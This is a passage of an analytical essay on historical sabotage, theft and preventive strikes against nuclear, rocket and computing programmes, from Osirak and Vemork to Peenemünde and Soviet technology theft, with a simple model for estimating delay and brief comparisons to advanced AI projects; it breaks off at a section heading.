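# Sabotage and Strikes Against Nuclear and Other Strategic Programmes, and What They Suggest for AI

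## What do states attack in a technology programme, and how is the effect measured?

Since the Second World War, states have tried to hold back one another's strategic programmes by stealing from them, tampering with their equipment, killing their staff and bombing their sites. A strategic programme is a state-backed project that rivals believe could shift the balance of power, such as an effort to build a bomb, a missile or an advanced AI system. Sabotage is deliberate, covert damage to such a programme. A preventive strike is an open military attack meant to stop a capability that does not yet exist.

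Officials and scholars often disagree about whether an attack worked, even when they accept the same basic facts. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq. Nobody disputes that the bombs wrecked the reactor, but assessments of how much this delayed Iraq's bomb differ widely. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later put the delay at as much as 15 years. Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, concluded that the raid caused no substantial delay and may even have sped up Iraq's programme. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls the raid successful "in the sense that it destroyed Osiraq" and notes that scholars still argue about the rest. Opinion is also divided on Stuxnet, the software that attacked Iran's uranium plant. Many people first took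 it for a major setback, but Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that it may have benefited Iran on balance.

Part of the trouble is that "worked" can refer to the building, to the bomb or to the government that wants the bomb.

### What there is to attack

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) for its explosive core, a design that makes the material explode, and people who know how to produce both. The material is the hardest part to get. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, calls its scarcity the main constraint on building weapons. There are two routes to obtaining it.

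One route to weapons material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a weapon needs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Power stations typically use fuel at 3.5 to 5%, anything from 20% up counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is at about 90%. Separating the two isotopes is slow and expensive because they behave almost identically. The usual tool is the centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that does only a little of the separation, so a plant runs thousands of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that operators can reconfigure a plant that makes power-station fuel to make weapons material. This is one reason rivals worry about plants that a government describes as civilian.

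The other route uses a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium. Workers then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. This is chemically easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

How hard it is to set a programme back depends on whether it has a bottleneck, a part whose loss holds up everything else because nobody can quickly replace or bypass it. A reactor can be a bottleneck because it is one large object that takes years to build. A centrifuge plant consists of many small machines, which the owner can replace in batches or spread over several sites. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main bottleneck when Israel bombed them, whereas an attacker would probably have had to destroy several facilities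 to set Iran back significantly.

An advanced AI project needs compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips, as well as data centres to house the chips and a large, steady supply of electricity to run and cool them. Engineers use the chips to carry out a training run, a computation that can last for months and that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Engineers normally save the weights at intervals during the run, so an interruption loses the work done since the last save. The project also depends on its methods, meaning the algorithms, the training data and a good deal of practical know-how. A thief could copy the methods that are recorded in code, but only the staff know the rest.

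### The means, from secret to open

Theft is the least visible way to attack a programme. A spy who copies drawings or code leaves the originals in place, so theft by itself does not slow the target down. It speeds up the thief's programme or shows the thief where the other side is weak. An attacker can go further by arranging for the target to acquire equipment or information with a hidden fault. According to Reiter, Israel filed a false laser patent in the late 1970s to mislead Arab nuclear researchers. Such a fault can do harm until somebody finds it, and finding it gives the target reason to re-examine everything else from the same source.

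A computer attack destroys data or alters the software that controls machines, and the operators may at first mistake the result for an ordinary breakdown. Killing staff removes experience that may not be written down. The killing is public, although the government behind it can deny involvement. An air strike is the most open of these methods, since the target can see at once what it has lost and usually knows who did it.

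*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Belfer Center, 2011) covers air raids and commando operations, as well as covert actions against Iraqi and Iranian scientists, technology on its way to Iraq, and the software that ran Iranian centrifuges. The effects of the covert actions are harder to assess, because outsiders seldom learn how many machines failed or whether they would have failed anyway.

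### Four measures of effect

Physical loss is the damage an attack does and the people it kills. It is the easiest effect to observe, but first reports of it can still be misleading. The Trump administration declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated" after the air strikes of June 2025, then attacked it again eight months later. Writing on the day the second campaign began, Gerami (2026) warned in *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* that Washington could not reliably assess the damage without troops on the ground.

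Lost output is what the damaged part would have produced before it was repaired or replaced, measured in units such as kilograms of enriched uranium or hours of chip time. Delay is how much later the programme reaches a capability, or would reach it, than it would have without the attack. The last measure, the change in the target's intent, has no natural unit, so analysts look at money and staff, and at whether the government still lets inspectors in.

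A large effect on one of these measures does not always mean a large effect on the next. A plant with spare machines in storage can suffer heavy physical damage but lose little output. Lost output causes no delay if the programme is waiting for something else. Reiter argues that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved the problems of weapon design. Gerami writes of Iran that strikes can destroy facilities but "cannot account for the material already produced", so a state that has lost its whole enrichment plant may still be close to a weapon if it kept its enriched uranium.

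An attack can also delay a programme while strengthening the state's intent to build a bomb. Iraq lost its reactor in 1981, and by Reiter's account Saddam Hussein responded with a far larger programme, hidden from inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief offers a hypothesis about when this is likely. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a willing foreign supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner. It has also spent heavily on the work, and powerful people at home have a stake in it, so an attack may settle an argument in favour of building the bomb. She expects mixed results for states in between. The hypothesis is hard to test with so few cases, but it suggests that strikes cause the longest delays in programmes with little infrastructure, which are also the least dangerous.

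### The missing comparison

Of the four measures, governments usually quote delay, which is also the only one that nobody can observe. Delay is the gap between when the target would have built its weapon without the attack and when it builds one after the attack. The second date is known only if the target eventually builds a weapon. Iraq never did, so both dates in its case are estimates.

Reiter splits the comparison into three questions, which are how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, whether inspectors and the French suppliers would have noticed and stopped it, and what the Iraqi programme did after the raid. The CIA put the reactor's potential output at about 1 kg of plutonium a year, the Iraqis at about 2 kg, the French at about 4 kg and the Israelis at about 8 kg. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),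 which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first-generation bomb. Iraq could therefore have had material for a bomb every year on the Israeli estimate, but only every eight years on the CIA's.

Israel, which bombed the reactor, gave the highest estimate. The estimate may still be right, but an attacker has an interest in a large number because it makes the threat look urgent and the raid look worthwhile. France had sold Iraq the reactor and had its own reasons to think the sale harmless. Target states also understate or exaggerate their losses. According to Reiter, Iraq used the raid to pretend that its nuclear projects were finished. A claim about delay is therefore of little use unless it comes with its assumptions, especially about how fast the programme was moving before the attack.

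### Working out a delay

A simple calculation helps to discipline such claims. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a plant has 9,000 centrifuges and makes 90 kg of enriched uranium a month. An attack destroys 1,000 centrifuges, and the owner needs six months to replace them. During that time the plant makes 80 kg a month, so it loses 60 kg in all, or two-thirds of a month's normal output. If the programme needs 1,080 kg, it finishes in about 12 months and 20 days instead of 12 months. A report that the attack destroyed 1,000 centrifuges and that repairs took six months would be accurate, but it could make the delay seem much longer than it was.

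The general rule follows directly. Let the plant make *r* kilograms a month, and let it lose a share *f* of its capacity for *T* months. The lost output is *f* × *r* × *T*. Once the repairs are complete the plant again makes *r* a month, so it needs (*f* × *r* × *T*) ÷ *r* months to make up the shortfall, and *r* cancels:

**delay ≈ share of capacity lost × repair time**

In the example, the delay is 1/9 × 6, or two-thirds of a month. An analyst can use the rule without knowing the plant's output, which is often secret. When an attack destroys the whole capacity, as with a single reactor, *f* equals 1 and the delay is the full rebuilding time.

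The rule holds only if the owner restores the lost capacity before the work ends. If the programme had needed only 240 kg, production would have taken 2⅔ months with all its machines and 3 months with the remaining 8,000. That delay of a third of a month is half what the rule predicts, because the work would have ended before the repairs were finished. If the owner never replaces the machines, the shortfall keeps growing, and the 1,080 kg take 13½ months, a delay of a month and a half.

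An attack delays a programme only if it damages a part that limits the pace. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) treats a weapons programme as a network of tasks, some of which cannot start until others have finished. The chain of tasks that takes the most time sets the completion date. Suppose that producing the material takes 36 months, designing the weapon takes 48, and both start at the same time. A six-month delay to the material doesn't change the completion date, because the design still takes longer. An 18-month delay pushes completion back by six months, because the material had 12 months of slack.

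The model in Brown and colleagues also includes the target's response. The attacker moves first and chooses which tasks to delay. The project's manager sees the damage, then spends money to speed up other tasks or switches to another technology, such as a different way of enriching uranium. The attacker's best plan is the one that delays the project's completion the most when the manager responds as well as possible. The model assumes that the attacker knows every task, its duration and all the manager's options. Real attackers know much less, so they may easily target a task that can run late without delaying the project.

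Counting broken machines can also understate the effect of an attack, because machines that the attack never touched may stop. If the operators in the example shut down the 8,000 surviving centrifuges for a month to look for the cause of the failures, they lose another 80 kg, which is more than they lost from the breakages.

The owner may also rebuild the plant to a larger size. If, after six months, it replaces the 1,000 lost machines and adds 1,000 more, the plant has 10,000 and makes 100 kg a month, 10 kg above its old rate. It then recovers the missing 60 kg in another six months. A year after the attack it has made 1,080 kg, the same as it would have made undisturbed, and from then on it is ahead. But this holds only if the extra machines were a response to the attack. If the owner had always planned to add them at that date, the undisturbed plant would also have grown to 10,000 machines,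 and the 60 kg would remain missing, a delay of about 0.6 of a month. An inspector who counted machines and weighed uranium would record the same figures in both cases, and would need to know what the owner had intended before the attack to tell them apart.

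## Did wartime attacks on heavy water and rockets slow Germany?

Historians know unusually well what Germany planned for its wartime uranium project, because an American mission called Alsos, which followed the advancing Allied armies, saved almost 400 of the German scientists' reports. They can compare these reports with what the Allies destroyed at Vemork, the factory in southern Norway that supplied the project's heavy water.

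The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply four times between November 1942 and February 1944, and Germany ended the war with neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The German army had lost interest in the nuclear project months before the first attack, though popular accounts often attribute Germany's failure to the attacks.

### Why Germany depended on Norway

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting uranium nucleus split others. In natural uranium the reaction dies out unless a material called a moderator slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, and so does extremely pure graphite. Enriching uranium was beyond the German physicists' capabilities, so a reactor was their most realistic goal. A large enough reactor would also have produced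 plutonium.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, tested the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, follows the usual account that this was an experimental error, which left Germany reliant on Norwegian heavy water. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and put the Siemens graphite's absorption, a measure of how readily a nucleus captures a neutron, at about 7.7 millibarns. One of Bothe's colleagues had worked out that a graphite reactor could not run above 7.8, so the material was barely usable. The best American graphite, by the same recalculation, came in at 4.1. The Americans made it from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania,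 while the German graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons.

However, in 1947 a former Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, that the firm could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which drives off most impurities but leaves the boron. If Bothe simply made a mistake, Germany could have ended its dependence on Norwegian heavy water by repeating a measurement. Park and colleagues make the more detailed case, and if they are right, heavy water was a real bottleneck.

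Heavy water was also a bottleneck in a single place. A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of it, and extracting it with an electric current takes an enormous amount of power. Norsk Hydro had the cheapest hydroelectricity in Europe and used it at Vemork, near Rjukan, to make hydrogen for fertiliser in the world's largest plant of its kind, with heavy water as a by-product. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) reports that output rose from about 20 litres a year to a ton after Germany occupied Norway in 1940. German physicists thought a reactor would need four or five tons.

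Germany had proposals for making heavy water at home instead of in Norway. Two of the project's chemists proposed a German plant at the end of 1941. A German army report of February 1942, which Park and colleagues translated, describes new processes that could make many times the Norwegian output inside Germany. Waltham writes that the army preferred to expand Vemork because that was cheaper.

### Four attacks on one supply

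France had already removed Vemork's stock of heavy water without violence. In March 1940, before the German invasion, a French officer negotiated with Norsk Hydro for all 185 kg and took the cans to Paris by way of Scotland.

In the spring of 1942 the British decided to stop heavy water production at Vemork. They knew that Germany was increasing output there but very little about what it wanted the heavy water for. On 19 November two aircraft left Scotland towing gliders with 34 soldiers, who were to land near the plant and blow it up. Both gliders and one of the aircraft crashed in bad weather, and the plant was not damaged. Forty-one men died, some in the crashes and the rest killed by their German captors.

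On the night of 27–28 February 1943, nine British-trained Norwegian soldiers got into the cellar where the last stage of production took place and blew up its 18 cells with a few kilograms of explosive. Nobody was killed. Waltham puts the loss at 500 kg of heavy water. Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*, report that the plant was out of action for one and a half to two months but that production stopped for five, probably because water has to pass through a long series of cells before it reaches full strength. At a ton a year, five months of lost production comes to about 420 kg. If the 500 kg was existing stock, Germany lost about 920 kg in total, most of a year's supply.

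Production restarted sooner than the Allies had expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, pressed for a heavy air raid, and on 16 November 1943 the Americans sent 173 bombers. They badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines, and killed 21 Norwegians. The heavy-water cells, in the cellar of a seven-storey concrete building, were almost undamaged. Germany still gave up heavy-water production at Vemork for good. Waltham attributes the decision mostly to fear that further raids would endanger explosives production on the same site, so the raid worked by threatening something Germany valued more than heavy water.

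Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water, which was at various concentrations, to German plants for finishing. On 20 February 1944 three Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* as it carried the shipment across Lake Tinnsjø. Most of the heavy water sank with it, and fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died. Production in Norway had already ended, and later that year the Germans dismantled the equipment and took it to Germany, where quarrels with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents had stalled work on a replacement plant.

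The four operations killed at least 80 people, including 35 Norwegians who died in the bombing and on the ferry. Jomar Brun, an engineer who helped set up heavy-water production at Vemork, later calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons from the plant and might have received twice that without the attacks.

### Would more heavy water have made a difference?

The German bomb effort was already over. In December 1941, with the army stalled outside Moscow, the army's research office told the institutes that it could justify uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. Early in 1942 it handed the project to civilian authorities. In June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he had dropped the idea by the autumn, after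 the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. A modest effort to build a reactor continued, perhaps to power submarines.

The first American reactor ran in December 1942, and the United States first tested a plutonium bomb about 31 months later, in July 1945, with almost unlimited money. At that pace, Germany would have needed a working reactor by about October 1942, before the first attack on Vemork, to have a bomb by its surrender in May 1945. It would also have needed large production reactors and a way to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and Reed notes that its scientists apparently did little research on extraction.

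This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claims for the sabotage. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* argues that the months lost at Vemork "may very well have prevented a German victory", but Germany was not close enough to completing a bomb for a few months to matter. The Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history, says more cautiously that the February 1943 raid helped to hinder the German programme.

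The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes, in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues, concludes that the operations had only a modest effect on the German programme and played no part in the decision to give up the bomb. Physics World's *A daring raid*, a review of a popular history of the sabotage, largely agrees and lists poor funding, internal disputes and Allied bombing among the project's other problems. Waltham gives most weight to the project's small size. It never had more than 70 scientists, and only about 40 of them spent more than half their time on the reactor.

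Writers who attribute Germany's slow progress to its own physicists disagree about what went wrong. In an extract in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the Allied bomb, argues that they overestimated the size of a weapon because they never carefully calculated how much uranium it needed. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, is much kinder to Heisenberg and suggests that he refrained from doing the calculation, relieved that the government had spared him a moral choice. Neither explanation involves the heavy water attacks in Norway.

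A shortage of heavy water, however, was plausibly one reason Germany never achieved a chain reaction in a reactor, according to Grimnes. The quantities are consistent with this. The physicists wanted four or five tons. On Brun's figures, they would have had about five without the attacks but in fact had half as much.

However, a better-run German project might have reached a chain reaction despite the sabotage, provided it also found the extra uranium it needed. The last German experiment, in early 1945, used about 1.5 tons of heavy water, and by Reed's account it would have had to be about 50% larger to sustain a chain reaction. Scaling up the heavy water in proportion gives roughly 2.25 tons, slightly less than Germany had received in total. But some of that stock had been spoiling through contact with air, and two rival reactor groups had worked separately until near the end of the war.

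None of this was known in London in 1942. The Allies knew that their own physicists thought a bomb possible and assumed that Germany's might be ahead. From the spring of 1943, however, British intelligence increasingly believed that the Germans did not expect a weapon in time to use it in the war. Both operations that killed Norwegian civilians came after that. In a November 1944 analysis, the British still found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the purpose of the German work, so Njølstad's claim, in his introduction to the volume, that the campaign ended Allied fears of a German bomb for good seems too strong.

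### The rocket centre at Peenemünde

Germany gave its rocket programme the priority that its uranium project lacked. On the night of 17–18 August 1943, the British sent 596 bombers in three waves against Peenemünde, the research centre on the Baltic coast where engineers were developing the V-2 ballistic missile. The Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* (2023) describes the heavy losses in the third wave, which arrived as German night fighters returned from Berlin after a decoy attack had drawn them there. The British lost 40 bombers and more than 200 airmen.

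The raid's main aim was to kill the people who designed the rocket. Bombs destroyed about three-quarters of the buildings in the scientists' housing estate, but good shelters saved most of the 4,000 people there. About 170 died, including Walter Thiel, who was in charge of the rocket's engine, and another senior engineer. Misplaced target markers led a third of the first wave to bomb a labour camp about three kilometres away, killing at least 500 forced labourers. The wind tunnel was undamaged, and test launches resumed on 6 October, seven weeks after the raid.

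Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to half a year:

| Who made the estimate | Delay to the V-2 |
|---|---|
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, 1945 | Raid "not effective" |
| Walter Dornberger, head of the rocket programme | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Joseph Goebbels, propaganda minister, 1943 | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Webster and Frankland, British official historians, 1961 | Perhaps 2 months, counting raids on other sites |
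| John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target | 6 months |

Searby's figure, from an account published by The National Archives in London, is the outlier. He also believed that the raid had killed 250 scientific workers. The American survey's estimate, at the other end of the range, is no more reliable, because Soviet forces held Peenemünde and the survey's investigators never saw the site. The most likely delay is one to two months. The University of Florida's *Operation Hydra*, a recollection by the son of a man who worked at Peenemünde, also gives two months.

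The delay was short partly because the rocket was not ready for mass production anyway. A British intelligence report of June 1943, in the online archive German History in Documents and Images, described persistent trouble in controlling the rocket in flight and judged that the engineers would rather wait until at least the following year. While the design still had faults, the loss of a factory hall mattered little compared with the loss of test time and the deaths of engineers. Webster and Frankland base their estimate partly on the slower correction of those faults.

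### Going underground

After the raid Germany moved V-2 testing to Poland and production to the Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels under the Harz mountains, where concentration-camp prisoners built the rockets. Some dispersal had begun in 1942, so the raid was not the only cause. The economic historian Adam Tooze nevertheless calls the bombing highly successful, because moving a planned production of 12,000 missiles was a huge task. More people died making the rockets than were killed by them, according to WW2 Days' *RAF Damages Nazi Rocket Site*, a popular history page. The tunnels gave the factory the kind of protection from bombs that Iran later sought for its enrichment plants.

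Heavy water production was much harder to move. The army had looked at copying the Norwegian process in Germany but found that the country lacked the cheap electricity, and the army's own alternatives were still unbuilt when the attacks began. The Allies could therefore keep attacking the same valley. Germany could move the drawings, surviving engineers and machine tools out of Peenemünde, so a second raid there on the same scale would have hit much less of the programme.

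The reactor scientists also ended up working underground. Bombing had already driven part of their Berlin institute to southern Germany in 1943. At the end of January 1945, the last Berlin group packed up its uranium and heavy water and eventually headed for Haigerloch, a village where contractors had enlarged a wine cellar cut into the rock. Reed records that most of a month passed before the group could begin rebuilding its experiment there. American troops captured the cellar on 23 April.

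## What did theft and doctored exports do to Soviet technology?

While the Allies were attacking Germany's heavy water supply, Soviet agents were stealing the secrets of the Allies' own bomb. Such a theft is measured by the time it saves the thief, which is as hard to establish as the delay an attack causes.

### What the atomic spies saved

The best known of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain sent in 1943 to join the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, he developed many of the designs and equations behind the first bombs and passed technical details to a courier in New York and Santa Fe. The Nuclear Museum says he also gave away information about the hydrogen bomb. Decrypted Soviet cables exposed him in 1949, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

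The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved it are fairly similar. The Nuclear Museum cites experts who put it at one to two years, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, as saying that the spies as a group had saved "maybe one or two years at most". In 1946, American intelligence had forecast that a Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953. The test came a few months to four years earlier than forecast, but the forecasters were guessing at the pace of a secret programme.

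Flerov gave a modest figure because the Soviet Union still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium. A stolen bomb design saves time only if the design would otherwise have been finished later than the plutonium. A stolen AI model is different, because the weights are the finished product. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb. This angered the scientists, who published the secret record. They accepted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that they still had many problems to solve. Both groups had reputations to defend, but a saving of about a year is consistent with either account.

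### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union had started well in computing. In 1951 it became the first country in continental Europe with a working electronic computer that stored its own program. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, describes how quickly it then fell behind. The military and important industries used the M-20 and its successor, and Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models combined over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

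IBM's next product was System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build their own family, the Unified System or Ryad ("series"), with the same architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs depend on. V. K. Levin, who ran the preliminary project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that officials also considered British and German designs and did not choose IBM's until the end of 1969.

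Much of the copying did not require spying. Levin writes that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) lists virtually every means of collection, open and secret, but concludes that IBM's documents, some public and some proprietary, helped more than its hardware. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken a System/360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. The first System/360 at Levin's institute was a licensed, second-hand machine that began operating in 1971.

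The Soviet bloc avoided many of the risks of developing a new design by following a proven one, and the CIA judged that this sometimes saved manpower and time. The main attraction was IBM's software, because Soviet engineers had little of their own. However, Western experts thought the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The lowest layer of IBM's code was tied to the speed of IBM's circuits and was practically useless on Soviet ones, so engineers had to rewrite it. Managers also struggled to motivate young programmers to translate somebody else's work.

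The CIA's larger criticism was that the bloc had tied itself to a foreign design. New Soviet machines would have to stay compatible with the old ones, and therefore with IBM's. The CIA put the bloc's lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to be roughly 15 years in the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Soviet designers also picked up Western ideas that had not worked out. In one mistake that nobody had planted, they gave a large computer, the ES-1050, 12-layer circuit boards, probably because Western journals had praised such boards. American designers had since lost enthusiasm for them because too many came out defective, and typically used no more than four layers for the same job.

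Goodman's history gives some reason to doubt that copying caused the lag, since the Soviet Union was already far behind before the Ryad project began. He attributes the lag to isolation, to travel restrictions that kept Soviet specialists away from Western colleagues, and to a military that did not press for better machines. He also credits foreign technology with much of the progress of the 1970s.

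Levin defends the decision more directly, arguing that the Soviet engineers adopted only IBM's architecture and designed the machines themselves, and that the European firms they might have copied later fell further behind IBM. He had favoured IBM's design from the start, so he is defending his own choice. But in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin acknowledges that the computers were unreliable, the factories coordinated poorly, and it took until 1985–87 to provide good interactive use from many terminals, by which time personal computers were taking over.

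The critics would need to show that a Soviet design would have done better, and Soviet designs had been losing ground for a decade. Copying IBM probably did guarantee that the bloc would stay some years behind, but it is much less clear that the bloc would otherwise have caught up.

### The embargo and Line X

Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which goods to withhold from communist countries. In March 1974 President Nixon approved new American rules for computers. They allowed the sale of somewhat more powerful machines than before, but restricted the sale of know-how and banned the sale of the largest computers, which were useful for weapons calculations and code-breaking. The rules came from a study led by Gus Weiss, a White House economist. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), his article for the CIA's journal, describes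 what he later learned about the Soviet response.

The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1970 to steal science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined Soviet trade and scientific delegations. On a visit to Boeing, one Soviet visitor put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected that the theft was organised, but they had only anecdotes as evidence.

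The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. In 1981 he began supplying documents to French counterintelligence, which codenamed him Farewell. He had an earlier French contact, Prévost, who had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981. Vetrov's 4,000 documents named more than 200 Line X officers, gave over 100 leads to their recruits and listed the technology that the Soviet Union still wanted.

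By Weiss's account, Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests it received. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave a lower figure, estimating that all Soviet collectors together fully or partly met about a third of requests each year. The two figures may be compatible. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet about 70% of any year's requests within three years.

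The Pentagon's report gives the fullest figures on scale. Soviet collectors acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, and by the early 1980s more than 5,000 military research projects a year were benefiting from them. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a radar. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number.

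The effect on Soviet weapons is harder to judge. Some research projects finished two to five years sooner. Advanced weapons still took about as long to enter service, but they were better when they arrived. It is also unclear whether theft saved money. The Soviet Union reserved about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases in the late 1970s, or 2.5 billion over five years if it spent the full amount. Its ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. That total covers only some of the acquisitions and leaves out the value of the better weapons, but Soviet managers had an incentive to inflate it. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls and had reason to present the losses as large.

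CoCom's list clearly did not stop the Soviet Union from acquiring Western technology. About three-quarters of the acquisitions Soviet officials rated most significant were probably under some form of Western government control, such as an embargo or a secrecy classification. Still, the Pentagon took the unmet requests as a sign that controls and counterintelligence had some effect. Weiss makes a stronger claim for one part of the embargo, the ban on the largest computers. He cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never made a supercomputer of its own. Goodman's explanations for the earlier lag would also account for part of that gap.

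### What Weiss proposed

In January 1982 Weiss met CIA director William Casey and suggested using the Soviet shopping list. American agencies would let Line X obtain the items it wanted, altered so that they looked genuine on arrival but failed later. The embargo helped because a buyer who had smuggled in a machine could not easily ask the manufacturer why it had stopped working.

Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic. Weiss writes that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. He also writes that the Soviet space shuttle used a design NASA had rejected.

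These statements are short and give no dates, places or numbers of failures. Weiss was close to the beginning of the scheme, but others ran it, and he cites a report in an aviation magazine for what they did. His notes also cite a 1995 book on Reagan's strategy and a conversation with a head of NASA. His article is good evidence that the programme existed, but much weaker evidence of how much damage it did.

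Casey also had his deputy use Vetrov's documents to brief the NATO governments, which led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss credits this step, more than the faulty goods, with the collapse of Line X in Europe.

### Did doctored software blow up a pipeline?

The most famous story about the operation comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. It does not appear in Weiss's article. Reed wrote that the KGB tried to steal pipeline-control software from a Canadian supplier and that American intelligence doctored the program first. He claimed that after "a decent interval" the software set pumps and valves to produce pressures the pipe could not withstand, causing the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

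Reed could have heard about the operation through his job, and he says that infrared satellites gave the White House a warning. Such a warning would be evidence of a fire, but not of its cause. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells his story on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. It notes that the group had found no primary sources or American government records to support the story. Reed himself says that nobody wrote memos of the discussions about how to use Vetrov's material. A month before Reed's memoir came out, a column by William Safire in the Taipei Times (2004) credited Weiss with the explosion. Safire had worked with Weiss under Nixon, but his column adds little to the evidence if he took the story from Reed.

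*KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, a Moscow Times article, reports that Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the story "rubbish". He said he knew of only one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. Builders had laid a pipe through marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. It floated up on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold of the night, and the flames spread to a second pipe 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt. Chelyabinsk lost its gas for one day, and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day. Neither pipe was part of the line that exported gas to Western Europe.

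The former KGB officer's account includes details that could be checked, though he has his own reasons to deny an American success. The dates also make Reed's story less likely if he meant the Tobolsk explosion. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reports from Reed's memoir that Reagan approved the scheme in January 1982. That would have left about three months before the Tobolsk explosion to alter the software, get it to the KGB, install it on a pipeline and let it run normally for a while. Accounts of the memoir put the explosion later, in the summer or around the end of October, but no record of a blast at either time has come to light. One as large as Reed describes should have left other traces, such as repair orders or a drop in gas deliveries.

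Weiss, who proposed the whole scheme, also wrote nothing about software or an explosion, though he was free to mention flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Secrecy might explain the omission, but the story more likely grew out of the turbines and an ordinary accident.

### Failure and distrust

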